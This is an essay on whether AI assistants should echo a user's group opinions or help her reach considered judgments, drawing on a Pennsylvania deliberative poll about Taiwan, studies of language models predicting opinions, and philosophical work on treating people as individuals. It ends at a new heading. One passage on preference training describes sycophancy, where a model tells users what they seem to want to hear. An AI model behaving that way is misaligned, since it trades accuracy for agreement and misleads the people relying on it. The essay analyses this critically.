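# Should AI Assistants Mirror a User's Group Opinions or Support Their Considered Judgments?

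## What could an assistant be reflecting when it answers a question of opinion?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini some questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to cap rents, how many immigrants to admit, or whether to fight for a friendly government abroad. An assistant can mirror the user by fitting its answer to the opinion that the user, or the user's group, already seems to hold. Or it can help the user reach a considered judgment, which is the view a person holds after weighing good information and opposing arguments under fair conditions. The two approaches often lead to the same answer, but sometimes they lead to opposite ones.

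A sizable minority of US adults ask AI assistants about politics or plan to. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

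### A Pennsylvania Democrat asks about Taiwan

In June 2025, 175 registered voters from across Pennsylvania spent a long weekend in Philadelphia for a deliberative poll. In such a poll, the organizers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefings, moderated discussion and time to question experts, and then survey them again. One proposal was that the United States should give Taiwan military support if China invaded. Support among Democrats rose from 30% before the event to 69% at the end, according to *America in One Room*, a summary of the results by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped run the poll.

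Suppose a Pennsylvania Democrat asks an assistant the same question. The assistant uses her party and state to give the majority view of her group, so it does not back military support. That answer matches what 70% of the group thought before the weekend and what 31% of the same people thought when they left.

The Taiwan example was chosen because opinion moved so much, and it shouldn't be treated as typical. Overall support for term limits on Pennsylvania's state legislators was 78% both before and after the weekend. Some individuals may have changed sides, but an assistant that followed the majority would have matched the same share of answers each time. Opinion on refugees also changed little. Wilkie (2025), in *After deliberation, Pennsylvanians want better rural healthcare, federal judicial reform*, reported that support for admitting fewer refugees rose by 4 points among Democrats and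 fell by 6 among Republicans, which left the parties 40 points apart. The Democratic majority did change sides on other proposals, though by smaller margins than on Taiwan. Democrats' support for requiring voters to show photo identification rose from 48% to 57%, and their support for automatic green cards for vetted foreign graduates of American colleges fell from 58% to 41%.

The Taiwan figures also need careful reading. At the first America in One Room event, in 2019, people rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), with 5 as the midpoint (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). If the Pennsylvania percentages use the same scale, the 70% who did not support the proposal include people who chose the midpoint or had no view, and "does not support" is a weaker position to mirror than "opposes". The party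 samples were also small. If 80 of the 175 participants were Democrats, chance alone could shift a figure like 30% by about ten points either way. The 39-point rise is well outside that range, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

A bigger difficulty for mirroring is that "what Democrats think about Taiwan" depends on how the pollster asks. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in a China Crisis* (2025) covers a national survey from July 2025, a month after the Philadelphia weekend. If China invaded, 63% of Americans favored sending Taiwan arms and military supplies, with similar majorities in both parties, but only 43% favored sending American troops. Democrats split almost evenly, 46% to 50%, on using the US Navy to break a Chinese blockade. "Military support" could mean any of these. When the Council asked about specific policies toward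 Taiwan and let people say they did not know enough to answer, at least four in ten took that option. An assistant echoing the Democratic majority would therefore back aid if it relied on the arms question but not if it relied on the Philadelphia one, and a large share of Democrats might have no opinion for it to echo.

The deliberators came to support defending Taiwan, but their support for raising defense spending by 5% a year fell from 44% to 29% over the same weekend, so they had not simply become more hawkish. Someone who knew only about the Taiwan shift would probably have guessed that support for the spending increase had risen.

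### Five things an answer can reflect

If the assistant comes down on one side of the Taiwan question, its answer could be tracking any of the following.

| What the answer reflects | In the Taiwan case |
|---|---|
| The group's stated opinion | 30% of Pennsylvania Democrats in support, so the answer leans against |
| The user's stated opinion | Whatever she has said about Taiwan, now or in an earlier conversation |
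| The group's considered judgment | 69% in support after deliberation, so the answer leans in favor |
| The user's considered judgment | What she herself would think after weighing the arguments, which nobody has measured |
| The model's default stance | The position the model takes when it knows nothing about her |

A tester can't tell from a single reply which of these produced it. "Yes, the United States should help" might come from a remark the user made last week, from the deliberative poll, or from a leaning the model shows to everybody. To find out, the tester has to change the details and ask again. If the answer flips when the user becomes a Republican, the model is fitting it to her party. If it flips when she states a view of her own, the model is following that view. If it stays the same throughout, it is most likely the model's default stance.

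That stance comes from training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue a passage in almost any voice, including either side of the Taiwan argument. To turn it into an assistant, they train it on example replies, then show people pairs of replies to the same request and ask them to pick the better one. They use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is close to 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Then they adjust the language model until its replies score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers now combine it with ratings from other AI models and with tasks that a computer can check.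 Raters record which reply looked better when they read it, not which they would prefer after days of debating the question. If raters tend to like replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. This is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or balance.

A balanced answer gives the relevant facts and the strongest case for each serious position without pressing any of them, so it reflects none of the five. On Taiwan, the case against fighting would include the dangers described in Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*: deaths probably in the tens or hundreds of thousands for each combatant, a risk of nuclear escalation, and worldwide economic losses that could reach tens of trillions of dollars. The case for helping would include Glaser's (2025) arguments, in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations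 Committee, that Taiwan's peaceful passage from authoritarian rule to democracy matters well beyond the island and that firm American public support helps deter an attack. The Philadelphia participants weighed similar considerations.

Every row of the table is a conclusion that somebody holds or would hold, whereas a balanced answer supplies the material for reaching one. The Pennsylvania Democrat could read such an answer and side with her party's initial majority, and the answer would still be balanced. An assistant that told her only that "informed Democrats support aid" would be giving her a conclusion, even if she would have reached the same one herself.

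### Two accounts of considered judgment

The phrase "considered judgments" has two main sources, which give it slightly different meanings. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls uses it for judgments a person makes in conditions favorable to judging well. He meant moral judgments, especially about justice. He excluded those people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The remaining judgments are the least likely to contain ordinary mistakes.

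James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who pioneered the deliberative poll, uses "considered judgments" to mean what the public would think about an issue under good conditions for thinking about it. For Fishkin and his colleagues, those conditions are time, balanced and authoritative information, discussion with people unlike oneself in moderated small groups, questions to panels of competing experts, and a confidential questionnaire at the end so that nobody has to conform to the group.

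Rawls's conditions mostly concern the state of the person judging. Someone who has opposed foreign wars all her life, and who thinks about Taiwan calmly and with nothing at stake, may come close to meeting them without having read any briefing papers. She would not meet Fishkin's conditions, which include new information and discussion with other people. Judgments are the end product of a deliberative poll, but Rawls uses them as starting points. He keeps those a person has already made that meet his conditions, and she can revise them as she tries to fit them together with general principles.

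The participants in Philadelphia held the judgments they reported, but the rest of Pennsylvania's Democrats never went through the weekend, so the 69% support is only an estimate of what they would have thought if they had. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that in deliberative polling generally, the "considered judgment of the public" describes a hypothetical public will, and the actual public may want something else. An assistant that used the 69% figure would be relying on that hypothetical and also guessing that this user is among the 69%.

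For an assistant talking to one person, the useful notion of considered judgment takes its conditions roughly from Fishkin and, like Rawls's, applies to an individual. A judgment can be more or less considered. Stephen Medvic, a political scientist at Franklin & Marshall College who has run similar forums, told Wilkie that the Philadelphia participants covered so many topics (about 60 proposals in three days) that the effect of deliberating may have been muted. He expected that more time on fewer issues would have moved opinion further. The 69% is therefore a more considered figure than the 30%, but more deliberation could still change it.

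### What the user is asking for

Whether mirroring is a fault depends largely on the request. If the Pennsylvania Democrat asks what Democrats in her state think about defending Taiwan, the group's opinion is the correct answer. The assistant should report the 30%, with the date and wording of the question, and ideally the 69% as well. It is then attributing an opinion to the people who hold it, not adopting it to suit her. Accurate reports like this also have a civic use. Revel and Pénigaud describe a "mirror criterion", by which citizens must be able to recognize themselves in a picture of public opinion if they are to govern themselves. They add a "reflective criterion", by which people should also examine what they want among plural and conflicting values. In their account, ordinary polls serve the mirror criterion but do little for the reflective one.

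She might instead ask for information, such as what a war would involve and what the arguments are. This is roughly what the 21% in the AP-NORC poll were doing or planning to do, and it calls for a balanced answer. The assistant can still mirror her party without stating an opinion, by picking the facts that people in her party tend to like.

A request for advice is harder. A user who asks "Should I support this?" wants a conclusion, so the assistant must either draw on something in the table or decline to give one. Using AI to decide whom to vote for, which 10% of respondents told AP-NORC they had done or would do, comes close to this kind of request. The choice between echoing a group and supporting a person's own judgment matters most in such cases. Users do not always make it clear which kind of request they are making. "What should someone like me think about Taiwan?" could be a question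 about the user's group or a request for advice, and the assistant may have to ask.

Finally, she might want the assistant to act for her, say by filling in her congressman's survey on foreign policy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. If she has told the assistant her view on Taiwan, her expectation is clear enough. If the subject has never come up, the assistant could infer an answer from her party, try to work out what she would conclude on reflection, or leave the item blank and ask her. She can read bad advice and reject it, but a wrong answer on the survey goes out under her name, perhaps without her seeing it.

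### Fact, value and the mixture

The content of the question matters as well as the form of the request. The number of ships the United States would probably lose in a war over Taiwan is a matter of fact, even though the estimates are rough. Democrats' beliefs about it don't change the right answer, and an assistant that gave Democrats one estimate and Republicans another would be misinforming at least one group. How much risk to American lives to accept for the survival of a distant democracy is a matter of value. Facts can inform a person's answer, but no expert can settle it for her.

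Most policy questions in polls mix facts and values. Whether to give Taiwan military support depends partly on whether the support would deter China or provoke it, and partly on what a person thinks is worth fighting for. Expert opinion doesn't settle the question for an assistant. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, surveyed experts and found widespread disagreement about both how the United States would respond to a Chinese attack and how it should.

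Fact and value can be hard to separate, even for professionals. In its Pennsylvania summary, the Deliberative Democracy Lab called it an "empirical premise" that vacant properties are "a missed opportunity for addressing pressing housing needs". Whether the properties are vacant is an empirical question, but calling them a missed opportunity assumes that housing is their best use.

Still, it helps to roughly separate facts from values. On the factual parts of the Taiwan question, the assistant can give the Pennsylvania Democrat the same answer it would give anyone, including the uncertainty. Her party and state are relevant, if at all, only to the part that depends on values, as a clue to what she cares about.

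## How well does a group's opinion predict what one member thinks?

Suppose an assistant knows that 30% of Pennsylvania Democrats support defending Taiwan and 70% do not, but all it knows about the woman asking is her party and state. One simple method is to give every Pennsylvania Democrat the majority view. Another is to pick each person's answer at random in proportion to the split, so that about 30% get the view in support and 70% get the other.

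If a share p of the group holds the majority view, giving every member that view matches what a share p of them think. If each member instead gets an answer drawn at random in proportion to the group's opinions, someone in the majority gets a matching answer with probability p and someone in the minority with probability 1 − p, so the answers match p² + (1 − p)² of the group on average.

| Share holding the majority view | Majority answer fits | Random draw fits |
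|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The majority answer always fits more people than random draws do, unless the group is evenly split or unanimous. But it makes the group look unanimous, so anyone who collected the assistant's replies to Pennsylvania Democrats would conclude that none of them wants to defend Taiwan. Random draws reproduce the true split but still give 42% of these Democrats a view they don't hold. A model can therefore represent a group accurately and misdescribe many of its members, because the split shows how many people hold each view but not which people. The chance that a random draw matches the user's view, p² + (1 − p)², is also the chance that two members picked at random agree, so the assistant learns no more about this user from a random draw than it would from asking some other Democrat.

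An assistant that guesses a user's views from her group's majority will make more errors as she asks about more things. If 70% of a group takes the majority side on each of ten unrelated questions, the average member agrees with the majority on seven, but fewer than 3% of members agree with it on all ten. Political opinions are related, so the real figure would be higher, but a person who holds her party's majority view on everything is still unusual.

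A high p doesn't show that the group label was useful, either. If 78% of all voters favor term limits, an assistant that guesses "in favor" for everybody will usually be right without knowing anyone's party.

### Scoring a model against a group

The discussion so far has assumed that the assistant has the correct split of opinion within a group. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models reproduce such splits. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model would continue with each answer letter, set aside the "refused" option, and rescaled the remaining probabilities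 to add up to 1. They could then compare the model's distribution of answers with the group's.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each bit of probability times the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. The score, which they call alignment, averages over a set of questions Q:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

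Here D₁(q) and D₂(q) are the two distributions for question q, |Q| is the number of questions, and N is the number of answer options. N − 1 is the largest possible distance, so identical distributions score 1 and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0. Counting steps matters because the options have an order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that only counted mismatches would score both the same.

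In an invented example, 10% of a group strongly support defending Taiwan, 20% somewhat support it, 40% somewhat oppose it and 30% strongly oppose it. One model puts all its probability on "somewhat oppose". To match the group, 10% of that probability has to move two steps to "strongly support", 20% one step to "somewhat support", and 30% one step to "strongly oppose". The distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. A second model that reproduces all four shares scores 1.

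The ranking reverses if we score the same two models against each member separately, treating that person's answer as a distribution with all its weight on one option. The first model again averages 0.77, but the second, which had the perfect group score, averages only 0.66 because two members picked at random are 1.02 steps apart on average. It predicts individuals less well for the same reason that random draws are less accurate than the majority answer.

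None of the nine models did well even on the group measure. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 groups were closer in their opinions to the overall US public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. They resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement among them.

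### Telling the model whom to speak for

A model's steerability is how closely its answers match a group's once the prompt identifies the group. Santurkar and colleagues measured it for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using three kinds of prompt: an answer to an earlier survey question, such as one about party; a short self-description; and an instruction to answer as a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever prompt produced the best match. This overstates how well the models would do in practice, because a developer without the survey results wouldn't know which prompt to keep. Even so, most models improved only modestly. They also tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst still lagged the others.

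Later studies are, if anything, less encouraging. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied a similar test to reward models, which score replies during training. Most of them matched group opinion better without a description of the group than with one. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in an ordinary prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the changes did not reliably bring the answers closer to the group's real opinion.

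In 2026, Pew tried out "digital twins" of people on its survey panel. For each person, a language model received demographic details and past responses, then answered new questionnaires in that person's place. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, in the companion chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

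Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity. The models made groups look too similar. Even with each respondent's full demographic profile in the prompt, the differences between groups in the median model's answers were about a fifth of their real size.

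Much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers collected the answers. Wang and colleagues kept each model's full set of probabilities, whereas Pew took one answer per respondent, which, they note, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. Suppose a model gives a Democrat a 60% chance of favoring some policy and a Republican a 45% chance. Averaging the probabilities leaves the parties 15 points apart. If the model always reports the more likely answer, every Democrat favors the policy and no Republican does. An assistant that takes a side in a conversation also gives one answer, so its users are more likely to see the exaggerated difference between groups.

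Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on a respondent's own answers or on the demographic profile in the prompt. Each prompt contained eight of the respondent's real answers to other questions, and in one condition the profile came from a randomly chosen respondent. When they grouped the Pew predictions by the profile in the prompt, the median model reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups. When they grouped the same predictions by the respondents' true demographics, it reproduced 12%. For example, people with household incomes above $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside retirement accounts than people with household incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. The median model predicted a gap of 51 points between people labeled with those incomes and 2 points between people who actually had them.

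Labels worked much better for circumstances than for opinions. With the correct profile, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in things like savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. A conventional statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers to the same questions reproduced 92% and 77%. So the profiles and earlier answers contained most of the information, but the language models failed to use it. The language models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

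### How opinions hang together

Even accurate answer shares for every question don't establish how one member's answers go together. Suppose 60% of a group supports sending arms to Taiwan and 60% supports higher defense spending. The people who support both could make up anything from 20% to 60% of the group. If the user has said that she favors sending arms, the chance that she also favors the spending could be anywhere from one in three to certain, and the range can't be narrowed using the two shares alone. The opposite shifts on Taiwan and defense spending in Philadelphia are a reason not to guess her view on one from her view on the other.

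Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested for this kind of failure in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (January 2026), using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, among them Germans, women, liberals and conservatives. They steered a small model, Phi-3, either by prompting it to answer from a group's perspective or by using OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. OpinionGPT came closer to the human answer shares than the unsteered model did for every group, and closer than the prompted model did for eight of the ten.

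For each pair of questions, the researchers then measured how closely the groups' average answers rose and fell together, and compared the overall pattern with the one in the human data. Prompting did better than OpinionGPT on this test, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.09, although OpinionGPT had been better at matching answer shares. Both correlations are poor, given that two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.999.

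This evidence is fairly narrow because it comes from one small model and the correlations are calculated across ten group averages. They describe how groups differ but show little about how one person's opinions are connected. An assistant talking to one Democrat needs to capture those connections, and the averages from Williams and colleagues can't show whether a model does.

### What her other opinions add

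Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, went back to the OpinionQA data and looked at individuals. They took pairs of people who matched on eight traits (region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income) and measured how far their answers agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

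κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of questions on which the two people gave the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person picks each option. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If two people would match on 40% of questions by luck and actually match on 70%, kappa is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. That is roughly what Hwang and colleagues found for demographic look-alikes, though the caption to their chart gives a figure nearer 0.4, which in the same example would mean matching on 64% of questions. Either way, people with the same profile disagree a great deal.

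The researchers then asked text-davinci-003 to predict individual answers to questions that mostly had three or four options. With no information about the person, it was right 43% of the time. Adding demographics and political ideology raised this to 47%. Using eight of the person's past answers instead, chosen for their similarity to the new question, raised it to 52%, and combining all this information raised it to 54%. When the options were grouped into broader categories, such as likely and unlikely, accuracy was 62% with no information, 65% with demographics and ideology, and 70% with everything. Demographics and ideology therefore added three or four points, while the eight past answers alone added nine points on the original options.

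Newer models show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that once a model had eight of a person's answers, adding 15 demographic details cut its error in predicting that person's views by 3% on the Pew survey and 1% on the international survey. Two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, gained about twice as much as the median open-weight model, but their gains were still small.

Politics may be a partial exception. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine small open-weight models could predict the newer stances of 5,775 members of the website Debate.org from their demographics, their older stances, or both. The average macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights "agree" and "disagree" equally and is near 50 for guessing, was 50.5 with no information, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with past stances and 57.8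 with both. Past stances helped on sports and entertainment, where demographics barely did, but on politics and religion demographics accounted for most of the improvement and past stances added comparatively little.

Two features of the study probably explain part of that. The "demographics" included people's own descriptions of their political and religious ideology, which are close to opinions themselves. And the past stances were whatever the person happened to have voted on, such as whether the X-Men would beat the Avengers, whereas Hwang and colleagues picked out the relevant ones. On the Taiwan question, the user's party may well predict her view better than a random assortment of her opinions would, but her views on Ukraine or military alliances would probably predict it better than her party does.

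### Interviews and value profiles

The most detailed models of individuals are built from long interviews. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when they retake the survey. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a relative accuracy of 85% means the twin gets 68% right. According to the summary of this research in *AI-generated survey data*, the interviews gave no advantage in predicting how people played economic games.

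More data about a person doesn't guarantee a more accurate digital twin. According to Wang and colleagues, the published version of *Funhouse Mirrors* found that twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins built from demographics alone. Kinzinger (2026) reports better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, where the best combination of model and settings correctly predicted 78.8% of held-back answers. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.59, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the variation in answers unexplained. The 78.8% isn't comparable with the 54% reported by Hwang and colleagues, because the questions and answer options differ and some surveys are much easier to guess.

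A value profile is a more compact description of a person. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) had a model read a sample of someone's judgments and describe in ordinary language the values that could have led to them. A second model then predicted the person's other judgments from that description. The profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the original examples. For the Pennsylvania Democrat, a profile might read "wary of sending troops abroad, but thinks democracies should help one another", and she could correct it if it were wrong.

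Sorensen also used the profiles to sort people into clusters, which predicted individual judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. An assistant could therefore predict a user's judgments more accurately from people who share her values than from people who share her party, age or state. It would first have to learn those values from her, and it would still be predicting what she thinks now, which may differ from what she would think after weighing the arguments.

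## Is it fair to answer a person as a member of a group?

An assistant that guesses the Pennsylvania Democrat's view of Taiwan from her party will often guess wrong. Some people would object even if it usually guessed right, because it should treat her as an individual. Others would say ignoring her party, faith or country would treat her worse.

### The case for mirroring

An assistant can ignore who is asking and still favor some users over others. Suppose its default stance is that the United States should defend Taiwan. Users from groups that agree will hear better arguments for their own opinion, while everyone else will have to argue with the assistant. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested matched some groups' opinions better than others', and the gaps remained when the models were told which group to speak for. If mirroring worked, it would close these gaps, because a Democrat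 and a Republican would each get an answer about equally close to what their own side thinks. But an assistant can stop favoring one side without taking the user's side. If it gives both users the best arguments each party has, neither is at a disadvantage. An uneven default stance is therefore a strong reason to represent neglected groups' arguments, but only a weak reason to repeat their conclusions.

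Understanding someone can also require knowing her group. Benjamin Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) describes an exercise by two legal scholars, Devon Carbado and Cheryl Harris. They adapted a university applicant's personal statement from Barack Obama's memoir, then cut every reference to his race or his parents' race. The result made no sense. A person's group can also change what other facts about her mean. Professors respond more often to white men who ask for mentoring, so the same record of mentors suggests more initiative in a student who isn't a white man. An assistant may likewise need to know what "conservative" means in a user's country, or that her family left China in 1949, to understand her question about Taiwan. This supports using group knowledge to interpret a question and identify concerns likely to matter to her, but not to infer her conclusions.

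Mirroring might also limit the power of developers. A few companies train the assistants that most people use, and if those assistants argue for their default stances, the companies push many people in the same direction, whether they mean to or not. An assistant that gave every group its own majority view would leave the balance between groups roughly where it was. That is a reason to mirror conclusions, but the argument is weaker within a group. The 30% of Pennsylvania Democrats who wanted to defend Taiwan before the Philadelphia weekend would all hear the majority's view, so each party would drift toward unanimity. The developer would also keep much of its power, because somebody has to decide which of a user's groups counts and which poll represents it. The Taiwan polls gave opposite majorities among Democrats depending on the wording, and a developer could pick either without users noticing.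 A balanced answer also limits the developer's influence, although the developer still chooses which positions are serious enough to include.

Finally, people often have good reason to trust their own communities. Nobody can study every policy she votes on, and a union member who has seen her union get working conditions right for twenty years has some reason to listen to it on trade. Munch and Knudsen argue in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* that some groups act in their own right, because they have something that works like beliefs, desires and intentions. People exercise part of their own agency through such groups, and anyone who treats them only as individuals overlooks that part. A party that adopts platforms and nominates candidates is presumably a group of this kind. Social categories such as "women" shape what people can do but cannot act, and neither can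 "Pennsylvania Democrats" in a survey table.

A user's trust in her group can justify giving her its conclusion as guidance, but few people have ever decided to trust a survey majority. The assistant can respect her trust by telling her where her party or union stands and letting her decide how much weight to give that position. If it presents the party's view as its own advice, she can't tell that she is deferring to the party.

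### The right to be treated as an individual

The US Supreme Court has often objected to racial classifications on the ground that government must treat citizens as individuals. Eidelson asked what treating people as individuals requires.

1. To respect something is to recognize what it is and to act in a way that fits its value.
2. What makes people individuals, in the sense that matters morally, is their autonomy. Physical separateness can't be the reason, since rocks are separate too, and conjoined twins are two individuals in joined bodies. Each twin has a will of her own and can make a life that is partly her own work.
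3. So to respect someone as an individual is to respect her as autonomous.
4. A judgment about her that ignores the choices by which she has shaped her life fails to do this. Eidelson compares it to sizing up a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials.
5. Anyone judging her must therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices, if it is relevant and reasonably available. Eidelson calls this the character condition. An "agency condition" adds that predictions about what she will choose must leave room for her to choose otherwise.

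These steps do not rule out using group information, which is wrong only when a label takes the place of a person's own choices. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, had already denied that the duty forbids generalizing. In the later article, he argues that respect can require adding facts to a judgment but never leaving out true and relevant ones.

Munch and Knudsen dispute the third step. They point out that locking someone up without cause violates her autonomy but doesn't obviously ignore her individuality, so violating autonomy can't be the same as ignoring individuality. They would replace autonomy with agency. Either way, an assistant would have much the same duty to attend to what this user believes, wants and intends.

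The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen reached a more permissive view in 2011. His view belongs with a wider doubt about whether "individual" evidence is a separate kind, which *What it means to respect individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) explains with a story. A flower seller in Shanghai takes Austin, a middle-aged white man, and the young Chinese woman standing near him for a couple. He may be relying on his company's research, which shows that such pairs in that shopping district usually are couples, or he may have overheard Austin say "sweetie". Both kinds of evidence combine a generalization with facts about Austin, even though the research looks like bare statistics and the overheard word looks like evidence about him as an individual. "Sweetie" suggests a couple only because people who use the word usually are one. The research applies to Austin only because of facts about him,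 including his age and where he is standing.

If all judgments about individuals rest on generalizations, treating someone as an individual can't mean avoiding generalizations. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, quoted in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018), instead requires taking into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not.

This defeats the crude objection to mirroring that any use of a group label is an insult. It is much less effective against Eidelson, who also accepts generalizations. Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen disagree about why the information matters. According to Munch and Knudsen, Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen turns a particular way of wronging people into a general duty to be careful with evidence. Beeghly illustrates the problem with someone who misjudges a cup in her cupboard because she ignored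 evidence about it. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, she has failed to treat the cup as an individual, yet she has wronged nobody. The definition must therefore be combined with an explanation of why people are owed more than cups, and autonomy is a plausible one.

Both accounts depend on what counts as "reasonably available". For Liu and Liang, a neglected piece of evidence is more available the more the resulting belief affects the person (I), and less available the greater the burden of getting it (C), so availability rises and falls with I/C. They imagine a fast-spreading virus and a vaccine that makes naturally immune people feel ill. Testing everyone for immunity first would take time, and many people would die as a result, so it is reasonable to vaccinate without testing. If the vaccine killed immune people, the reason to test first would be much stronger, although the burden of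 testing would be no smaller. When an assistant guesses someone's opinion, it can usually get the missing evidence by asking one short question. Even if a wrong guess about Taiwan does little harm, C is so small that her own view is about as available as evidence ever gets.

Liu and Liang build this ratio into a test of whether a belief shows enough respect:

Σ O(e) × C(e) > Σ NO(e′) × I / C(e′)

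The left side is the evidence somebody considered, where O is how strongly each piece supports the belief. The right side is the evidence they neglected, where NO is how strongly each piece would have counted against it. Oddly, an assistant that mirrors group opinion can pass with one user and fail with another for doing the same thing. If it assumes that a user opposes defending Taiwan and she does, her neglected opinion would not have counted against the belief, so the right side may be zero and the assistant passes. With an otherwise identical user who disagrees with her party, it fails. A better test for a system that answers many people would count how often the neglected evidence would have overturned the guess, which on the Philadelphia figures is about three times in ten.

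### Three users

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a Democrat in Pennsylvania. Should we defend Taiwan?" People choose their party, unlike their race or age, so Eidelson's character condition gives the assistant a reason to take hers seriously, as does her choice to mention it. But joining a party expresses broad commitments, so it is weak evidence of her views on a single foreign policy question. Say she adds that her brother serves in the Navy and that she spent ten years resettling refugees. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the assistant should give both facts whatever weight they have as evidence. On Eidelson's, it should pay special attention to the refugee work, because that is something she did with her life. On either account, an assistant that simply repeated the Democratic majority's view would ignore most of what she told it. It could fairly use her party to anticipate concerns, such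 as the cost of another war, as long as it also covered considerations that Democrats raise less often.

Now suppose she never mentions a party, and the assistant infers one because she wrote "undocumented immigrants" in an earlier message. Its guess about Taiwan then depends on two uncertain inferences. If the wording makes it 80% likely that she is a Democrat, 70% of Democrats don't support defending Taiwan, and everyone else divides evenly, the chance that she doesn't support it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66%. She may also have picked up the phrase from a newspaper, in which case it doesn't reflect the kind of choice Eidelson would count.

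Making the inference need not wrong the user. Beeghly discusses a photograph of Barbara Gittings on a gay rights picket line in 1966. A passerby might correctly guess from her short hair and her presence there that she was a lesbian, and Beeghly sees nothing wrong with that if the guess stays tentative and open to new evidence. A hidden guess that shapes an assistant's answer is hard to keep open in this way, since the user doesn't know there is anything to correct. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* discusses a judge who mistook a defense attorney named Stevenson for the defendant. It argues that thinking someone is probably the defendant might justify politely asking whether he is the attorney, but can't justify acting as though one knew. An assistant that suspects a user is a Democrat can ask her, or can write an answer that would serve her equally well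 if she weren't.

Neither worry applies when a user asks what her party thinks about Taiwan, because the answer makes no judgment about her. The assistant does have to work out whether she means the party's platform and its leaders' positions or the opinions of the people who vote for it. It should also avoid adding "so you probably feel the same".

### Predicting what a patient would want

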